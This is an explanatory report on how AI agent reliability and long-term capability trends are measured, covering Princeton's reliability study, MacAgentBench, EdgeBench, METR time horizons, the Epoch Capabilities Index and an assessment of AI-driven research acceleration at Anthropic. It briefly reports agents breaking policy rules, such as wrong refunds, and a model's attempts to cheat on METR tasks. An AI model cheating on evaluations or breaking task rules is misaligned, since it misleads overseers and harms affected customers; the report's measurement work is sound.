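Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, who divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, ran the most thorough test of repeated attempts. Using one scaffold per benchmark, they tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. The benchmarks were GAIA, with 165 questions, and the airline half of τ-bench, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

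In the study, each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. To test the agents under different conditions, the researchers had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. They also made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and in another test they changed the names and formats of the data that tools return. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the transcript for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

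The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero for models that allowed it. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. Agents in ordinary use often run at higher temperatures, so the study may make them look more reliable than they are.

With five runs, the study's (2p − 1)² measure of outcome consistency gives a task 1 if every run has the same outcome, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The first version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so its consistency figures aren't comparable with the current ones. The study's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains the correction. The corrected measure is still slightly too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance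 of success on every task should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2.

Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately so that good averages don't hide rare but serious failures.

They found that success rates rose much faster than overall reliability over the 24 months. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The table gives τ-bench figures for three of the models, taken from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

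| | Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | GPT-5.2 (2025) | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Runs with no broken rule | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Claude 3 Haiku failed about four runs in five and still scored 0.70 for reliability. Its consistency score was high because it repeatedly failed the same tasks. Its robustness score was high because robustness compares an agent's success rate under altered conditions with its usual rate, and Haiku's was about equally low in both. Since even a very weak agent scores 0.70, there is little room for improvement on this scale. From Haiku to GPT-5.5, the success rate closed 74% of the gap to 100%, and reliability closed a little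 over 60% of the gap to 1, so reliability on τ-bench lagged less than the raw figures suggest.

Reliability lags behind the success rate much more clearly on GAIA. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model succeeded on 62.8% of attempts and scored 0.79 for reliability. The weakest of the 15 agents succeeded on 12.9% and scored 0.69. GPT-5.5's success rate is 57% of the way from the weakest agent's rate to the maximum, but its reliability score is only about a third of the way.

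The reliability scores on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA also depend little on success. An agent that succeeded on only 25.7% of attempts had a reliability score of 0.82, higher than GPT-5.5's. The least successful agent and the most successful one, which succeeded on 79.2% of attempts, have the same outcome consistency of 0.84. This complicates another of the study's findings, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. But smaller models may also score well on consistency because they fail more tasks on every run.

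### Whether agents know when they will fail

Predictability has two parts. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate. Discrimination is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score about 0.5.

Rabanser and colleagues found a clear improvement in calibration, especially in Claude models. On τ-bench, however, an overconfident agent can improve its calibration just by succeeding more often. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would score 0.31, 0.70 and 0.89 at the three success rates in the table, almost exactly the models' actual scores. The GAIA results are better evidence of real differences, because three agents with similar success rates (31% to 35%) had calibration scores of 0.61, 0.66 and 0.81.

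Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where the most successful agent scores 0.57 and the least successful 0.73. Discrimination matters more than calibration to someone who wants to check only the doubtful results. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which fifth of its work is wrong.

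Predictability accounts for almost two thirds of the rise in overall reliability from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on τ-bench. Some of that rise may come from reasoning effort, because the study also tested GPT-5.2 at a medium reasoning setting, as a separate entry.

When tools failed or data formats changed, the ratio of an agent's success rate to its usual one was close to 1 for most agents. Agents were more sensitive to reworded instructions, for which the ratio on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a τ-bench agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, while a GAIA agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search.

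The largest improvement in the table is in following rules, which the overall reliability score leaves out. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 in 6%. The judge was a language model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across the models.

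### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately from success rate against the objection that better models will become reliable anyway. They accept that an agent with a 100% success rate is perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming full confidence. But they reply that current agents are far from 100% on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents approach the maximum score on old ones. Below 100%, two agents with the same success rate can still differ in whether they fail the same tasks every time.

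Simple arithmetic shows when the objection starts to apply. If an agent has a success rate of s over k runs of every task, the share of tasks it solves every time is at least

- 1 − k(1 − s)

An agent that averages 99% over five runs must solve at least 95% of the tasks every time. An agent that averages 80% could fail each task exactly once and so solve none of them every time. A high score therefore means high consistency only when it is very close to 100%, and only on the tasks in the benchmark.

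Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that consistency isn't always desirable. For example, a brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time isn't much use. They suggest that users weight the parts of reliability according to the job. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a good assistant if someone reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

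The study's main limitations are that it uses only two benchmarks and tests only one scaffold on each. A different scaffold could change an agent's consistency as well as its success rate. The τ-bench results are also imprecise because they cover only 26 tasks, each worth almost four percentage points.

### Repeating Mac tasks in different scaffolds

In *MacAgentBench*, Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the scaffold matters. They ran 16 models on 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications, with a limit of 50 steps. The simplest scaffold allows only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Agent S3 coordinates several agents. OpenClaw can also run commands and comes with a library of "skills", ready-made procedures for common jobs.

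The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in four attempts (pass@4), and the share it solved all four times (pass^4). The last column divides pass^4 by pass@4 to give the share of tasks solved at least once that the agent solved every time.

| Model and scaffold | Success rate | At least once | All four | All four ÷ at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
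| Claude Opus 4.6, simple | 39.2% | 48.5% | 28.4% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Agent S3 | 66.9% | 82.2% | 50.3% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 73.7% | 85.2% | 58.6% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4, simple | 58.4% | 79.9% | 36.7% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 60.7% | 82.8% | 38.5% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, Agent S3 | 37.4% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, simple | 14.5% | 29.0% | 4.1% | 14% |

The four attempts at each task were probably four different versions of it. Fu and colleagues wrote 169 basic tasks and made four versions of each, varying the wording and details such as file names and dates. Every pass@4 and pass^4 figure in their results is a whole number of tasks out of 169, which suggests that they counted each version as one attempt. If so, the results reflect both consistency and robustness to changes in the task, because an agent may fail one version over an awkward date rather than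 by chance. Someone who gives an agent similar jobs every week would also see both kinds of failure.

Switching from the simple scaffold to OpenClaw roughly doubled the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all four attempts, but hardly helped GPT-5.4, the other leading model. Much of OpenClaw's advantage came from its skills. On tasks that a skill covered, Opus 4.6 succeeded 89.4% of the time in OpenClaw and 84.3% in Agent S3. On tasks without one, it succeeded 45.6% of the time in OpenClaw, 48.8% in Agent S3 and 16.2% in the simple scaffold.

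These results also support Rabanser and colleagues' reply to the redundancy objection. Opus 4.6 in the simple scaffold and Qwen3-VL-32B in Agent S3 had similar success rates, 39.2% and 37.4%, but Opus solved 48 of the 169 basic tasks in all four versions, while Qwen solved 29.

A later model scored higher using only the screen. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a 69.2% success rate in August on physical Mac computers, 10.8 points above GPT-5.4 in the simple scaffold, even though the official checker gave no credit for any of the 12 clock tasks. The published result gives only the average, so it doesn't show whether the newer model is also more consistent.

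### Longer chains of steps

Repeating a task keeps its length fixed. Mittal, who found that step accuracy declined within long runs, also varied the number of steps while keeping each step the same. In one test, an agent has to follow a hidden chain of items. It must inspect each item with a tool to find the next one, so it can't plan the whole route in advance.

Seven of the nine models always succeeded on chains of two links. Qwen2.5-72B also succeeded every time with four links and 87% of the time with eight, but only 13% of the time with sixteen. If each link had carried the same risk of failure, 87% at eight links would have meant about 76% at sixteen. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell from 67% at eight links to 27% at sixteen, where a constant risk would have given 45%. On this task, success fell faster than a constant risk per link would predict, and good results on short chains were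 a poor guide to results on longer ones. The percentages fit about 15 attempts at each length, so the smaller differences between models could be due to chance.

Longer runs also give the model a longer history to read, which could be causing the decline instead. Mittal tested this on three other tasks, such as keeping track of several account balances. In the normal version, the agent received one instruction per turn and kept its full history. Each doubling of the number of instructions cut the odds of success by about 36%. When Mittal used the same numbers of instructions but shortened the history, each doubling cut the odds by about 50%. Putting all the instructions into a single message lowered success overall, but success declined with length about as much as in the normal version.

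Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the amount of text, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that cutting the history doesn't help and can hurt. Cutting it removes the agent's record of its own work as well as excess text, so the harm from losing useful information could outweigh any benefit from having less to read. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, text length alone somewhat reduced accuracy in several smaller models.

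The nine models date from 2024 and 2025 and the tasks are artificial, so the task lengths at which the models failed are weak evidence about current agents. Mittal's projections for real benchmarks are also unreliable. Mittal projects a 42% success rate on GAIA from an average step accuracy of 61% over eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

### More time on the same task

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail, but extra time on the same task can help it find and fix its mistakes. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's owner, measures the effect of extra time. It contains 134 tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific data analysis, mathematical proof and games, which took human experts an average of 57 hours each. Five models each made three 12-hour attempts at every task. Including some longer runs, the experiment totaled about 38,000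 hours.

The tasks have scores from 0 to 100 instead of a pass mark. An agent can submit its work to a hidden judge during a task, receive a score or comments, and try again. The researchers record the best score so far, so a failed experiment cannot lower an agent's result.

| | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
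| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

Single tasks often had long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all 134 tasks, though, each model's score followed a smooth curve:

- score after time t = M / (1 + (h / t)^β)

M is the ceiling that the score approaches, h is the time the agent takes to reach half of M, and β sets how steeply the score rises. Opus 4.8's published scores fit a curve with M of about 55 and h of about 45 minutes. On that curve, another 12 hours would add only about two points.

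The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic time axis, where each doubling of time takes up the same width. On a linear axis, Opus 4.8's score rises quickly and then levels off.

ByteDance Seed explains the shape by treating a task as a network of partial results, in which each result makes its neighbors easier to reach. Progress is then slow when the agent has few results to build on and slow again when few remain. If x is the share of the attainable score reached so far, its rate of growth is

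- dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Solving this equation gives the curve above. On that curve, x / (1 − x), which has the same form as the odds of success, grows by a constant factor each time the agent's working time doubles. The explanation assumes that the network is well connected and that harder parts take proportionally longer to search, neither of which the researchers measured directly.

The curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation in average scores. A close fit is unsurprising, because an average of best-so-far scores can only rise and is bound to be smooth. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39 for this one. The researchers also predicted the second half of each run from the first 6.5 hours and were off by less than one point. But scores change slowly by then. Opus 4.8 gained only 3.2 points between hour 6 and hour 12, so even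 a forecast of no change would have been fairly accurate.

This curve describes progress within one attempt by one model. It doesn't show how much better the next model will be, because a new generation can have a higher maximum score, faster early progress or both. Opus 4.8 scored almost as high in two hours as GPT-5.4 did in twelve, and GPT-5.5 passed GPT-5.4's 12-hour score within four hours.

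To compare generations, ByteDance Seed chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, roughly 7 points on average. It then measured how much each model's score rose in two hours. That gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A trend line through the top two models at each date shows the gain doubling about every three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved on their previous best, so the growth did not come only from submitting more often.

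The trend covers only about seven months and 18 selected tasks. It also can't continue for long on this scale, because an agent that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93. The doubling must slow as models approach that limit, even if their underlying ability keeps growing at the same rate.

### One long run or several short ones

An agent with 12 hours could also make several fresh attempts and keep the best one. ByteDance Seed compared the two strategies on 17 tasks with Opus 4.8. One continuous 12-hour run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts scored 36.1. The agent therefore gained more from building on its earlier work than from having several chances to get a lucky result.

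Letting Opus 4.8 keep a million tokens of history instead of 200,000 also raised its score on 42 tasks, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve, even though both versions could save notes in files. This agrees with Mittal's finding that shortening an agent's history makes the agent perform worse.

Feedback probably explains why more time helps so much on EdgeBench, while more steps hurt so much in Mittal's tests. In one EdgeBench run, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions, and only 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The rest did no harm, because the agent could use the judge's scores to decide which version to keep. Mittal's agents had no judge, and one wrong step usually ruined all the later ones.

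For the same reason, EdgeBench is closer to measuring whether an agent can succeed at least once than whether it will succeed every time. Its results apply best to work like speeding up a program, where a test can pick out the best version, and less well to work like issuing refunds, where every attempt has real consequences.

### Is the gap between occasional and consistent success narrowing?

On the Mac tasks, the share of tasks that Opus 4.6 solved on every attempt was far below its average success rate. The same was true of GPT-4o on τ-bench in 2024. The drop was smaller for Opus 4.6, but that doesn't show progress over time, because the tasks differ and GPT-4o had to succeed eight times in a row instead of four.

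The Princeton results allow a fairer comparison. Although the paper describes five runs per task, the τ-bench figures on its website fit three. GPT-5.5's 79.5%, for example, is 62 successes out of 78, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives that percentage. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9 for outcome consistency and every other task scores 1, so the published averages reveal how many of the 26 tasks had mixed results:

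| | Solved every time | Mixed results | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

The gap between occasional and consistent success, measured as the number of tasks with mixed results, fell only from seven for Haiku to five for GPT-5.5. With 26 tasks, that could easily be chance. But the number of tasks solved every time rose from at most three to at least 18. Of the tasks that each model could solve at all, Haiku solved no more than 30% every time and GPT-5.5 solved almost 80%. Consistent success therefore improved greatly on this benchmark, even though outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.83.

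Results on GAIA are less encouraging. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency was 0.60, so at least 40% of the questions had mixed results. The most successful agent had mixed results on at most about a quarter, which shows that the gap doesn't have to be that wide. But Princeton found that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable overall on GAIA than its predecessor. Any narrowing of the gap so far is clearest on tasks with a limited set of actions. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, whose average scores are much higher.

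## Fitted trends: task length and combined capability scores

An agentic benchmark can track progress only while agents score well above zero and well below 100%, a period that lasted about two years on OSWorld. Comparing models over longer periods requires a scale that stays useful for longer than any one benchmark. METR uses the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take humans, while Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. Progress looks fairly steady on both scales, but its estimated speed depends a good deal on which tasks and models the researchers include.

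### From task results to a time horizon

METR's original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives examples. Picking out the shell script from four filenames takes a person about three seconds, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. METR turns results on these tasks into a time horizon in four steps:

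1. Professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 21 of the original tasks it had no human attempts, so researchers estimated the time.
2. The agent attempts every task several times (about eight in the original study, six now). Each run passes or fails. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is roughly the level that people reached.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time, so that each doubling of the time counts equally.
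4. METR reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve is

- success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are then (h / t)^β. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which makes β almost exactly 1. Its odds of success are therefore 59 divided by the task's length in minutes. On a four-hour task, the odds are about 1 to 4, a success rate of 20%.

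A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals, which METR's March 2025 paper estimated at about seven months. The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. METR revised the tasks in early 2026, in a version called Time Horizon 1.1, and again in November.

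| Models | Tasks | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | original 170 | 207 days (166 to 240) | 3.4-fold |
| since 2023 | original 170 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6-fold |
| since 2023 | revised 228 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| since 2024 | revised 228 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | longer and more open-ended | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

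The drop in doubling time from about seven months to about four only partly reflects faster progress. On the original tasks, excluding models from before 2023 shortens the doubling time by about 31 days. Switching to the revised tasks shortens it by another 34 days, although most of the models are the same. METR found that the revised tasks lowered its task-length estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the fitted line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their mix of difficulty. The tasks changed again in the latest update, so its doubling time of 3.6 months doesn't mean that progress has slowed since the 89-day estimate.

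METR applied the same method to SWE-bench Verified and got a doubling time of about 70 days, roughly half the 143 days it found on its own tasks for models from 2024. The SWE-bench times are estimates for developers who already know the code. METR suspects that these estimates understate how long an outsider would need for the easier problems, which would make the trend too steep.

These comparisons qualify METR's view that the slope is more trustworthy than any single horizon. METR reasons that an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon by a similar proportion and leaves the slope unchanged. That holds if the tasks are unusually hard at every length, but if only the long ones are, recent models' horizons fall by a larger proportion than older models' and the slope changes.

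### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks the agent usually completes and longer ones it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results put only a weak upper limit on its horizon. Lee gives this as the reason its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, going from 5 to 66 hours would take 16 months. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

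The revision had helped somewhat. It raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

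Estimates at the top of the range are also sensitive to how the curve is fitted. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours. The estimate fell to about 12 hours after METR corrected a mistake in March in its regularization, a technique that discourages extreme curves. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

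### The November 2026 update

On November 20, METR replaced much of this patchwork with results for newer public models on longer, more open-ended tasks, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete still doubles about every 3.6 months.

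Earlier readings fit that rate. METR originally put o3's horizon at about an hour and a half. Going from there to a horizon of one 40-hour week in September 2026 takes 4.7 doublings in 16.5 months, or one every 3.5 months.

But the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. If people took half the estimated time to finish the week-long tasks, one of those doublings would disappear, and the rest would average about four and a half months. An error of that size would still leave an upward trend, but it would erase the difference between 3.6 months and the earlier 131 days.

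The update also includes tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR had already used similar material in September, when its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 included a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated, along with a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget (METR, 2026).

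Models are improving at designing evaluations, though. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the task, after rating every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are too few judgment tasks to measure how fast models are improving at them. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised that models did badly on them. A week-long horizon therefore describes self-contained work with a checkable result. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on companies' own research tasks are far shorter.

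### Whether 80% horizons keep pace

From 2019 to early 2025, the length of tasks that AI agents could complete doubled every 207 days at a 50% success rate and every 204 days at 80%. METR calls the two trends very similar, but they diverged with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was the longest METR had recorded, while its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, which The Decoder described as about the same as older models'.

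The LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives the earlier figures. OpenAI's o3 had horizons of 92 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, and GPT-5 had 137 and 25. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than tripled while the 80% horizon rose by about a third. The fitted curves for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 show where the improvement came:

| Task length | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
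|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 72% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 33% |

On the shortest of these tasks, nine months of progress added only five percentage points.

Chance could explain some of the gap. If Opus 4.5's estimated 80% horizon was right and the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons matched GPT-5's, its 50% horizon would be about 150 minutes. METR's original interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, 110 minutes to 21 hours, includes that value. The revised interval, 170 minutes to 12 hours, narrowly excludes it.

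Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons were both about two and a half times as long as Opus 4.5's, so the ratio between them stayed about the same, though METR measured Opus 4.6's horizons on the revised tasks. Over the ten months from o3 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled about every 3.3 months and the 80% horizon about every 5.4.

METR's claim can still be right about the longer trend. The 50% horizon doubled more than 14 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. The 80% horizon has fallen behind by about one doubling, which hardly changes the slope of a line through seven years of data. The lag matters more to someone deciding which tasks to give an agent now, because the 80% horizon in early 2026 was roughly the same as the 50% horizon a year earlier.

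### Criticism of the human-time scale

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. One objection is that the tasks are unrealistic because a program can score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin took this list from METR's paper, and METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

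METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons differed greatly. These findings are reasonable evidence that the growth isn't limited to tidy programming problems, but they don't cover truly messy work, because even METR's messier half consists of self-contained tasks that a program can score.

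Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, but most of the people timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The choice of people matters. When METR tested agents on real problems from its own code, they did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

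METR responds that even a tenfold error in the time horizons would only delay the trend. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which would take a little under two years at seven months per doubling, or a little over one year at four months. This response is reasonable if the error is the same at every task length, but it doesn't help much with the longest tasks, for which METR often has no human completion times.

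The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made the more basic objection that human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for AI. Models fail at some tasks that take a person seconds and easily complete others that take hours. METR accepts much of this. It says that tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty for models, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single task length describes what AI can do. Human time is still a useful predictor on METR's own tasks, where a linear fit to its logarithm accounts for about 83% of the variation in average success rates between tasks.

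### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An index can avoid human times altogether by estimating difficulty from the models' own scores. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this for many benchmarks at once. It applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, with C as a model's ability, D as a benchmark's difficulty and an added slope, α, for how sharply the benchmark's scores rise with ability:

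- ln(odds of success) = α × (C − D)

The fitting procedure finds the values that best reproduce all the published scores together. Two models needn't have taken the same benchmarks, as long as other models link them. If GPT-4 and Claude 3 took one test, and Claude 3 and GPT-5 took another, the index can place GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale. The index can therefore continue after a benchmark saturates, if some models have taken both the old benchmark and its replacement.

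The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The points have no natural unit, but the horizon trend gives a rough sense of their size. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon doubles a little over three times a year, or about once for every four points gained on the index.

A single overall score hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167, a difference equal to about two and a half months of progress at the usual pace.

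Scores in November 2026 were above the trend. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 and the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, 169. (Astra's score had risen from 166, probably because Epoch AI had added more results and fitted the index again.) On the trend, the top score would have risen by two to three points in the ten weeks between those releases, but it rose by five. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that jump within days, which makes an accident of timing less likely. Higher index scores don't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

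The speedup may also be limited to certain skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. It found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark in which models have no external tools. But that benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change in speed.

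### Faster progress inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a recent speedup comes from models the public can't test. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to training data, computing records and results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they found Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In a less precise overall conclusion, METR estimates that progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

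METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speedup. It attributes about 80% of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it calls that number very uncertain. It gives little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, because making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

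The estimate depends on which models and dates are included. Anthropic published a ratio of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and adding newer, unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. METR itself warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. It also warns that an index of easily checked tasks may overstate real improvement.

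Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the earlier pace. Cotra works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted version. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who found that too much was missing, and notes that METR depends on Anthropic for access.

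Other figures show a smaller speedup. A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than Epoch AI's 14 points a year. Public horizons don't show progress doubling in speed either. If each point on the index lengthens the horizon by the same proportion, progress 1.9 times as fast would cut a four-month doubling time to about two months. METR's November update found a doubling time of 3.6 months. Anthropic may have sped up more than its competitors, or its unreleased models may be further ahead than usual.

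### Lines, exponentials and S-curves

METR compared an exponential trend with linear and hyperbolic ones. In a hyperbolic trend, growth keeps speeding up until the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than either. METR also rejects a logistic trend, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. It notes that small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings, which is a good reason not to estimate one. But there could still be a ceiling, because the early part of a logistic curve looks the same as an exponential.

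Success rates on a single benchmark can look linear over a short period. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models in the same scaffold on 842 professional tasks, each with a checklist, and plotted their scores against release date. The "loose" score is the average share of checks passed. For checks on the finished work, the score rose by 1.32 percentage points a month when the agent was given written instructions for that kind of job, and by 1.14 points when it wasn't. For checks on whether the agent followed the required procedure, the score rose by 2.17 points a month.

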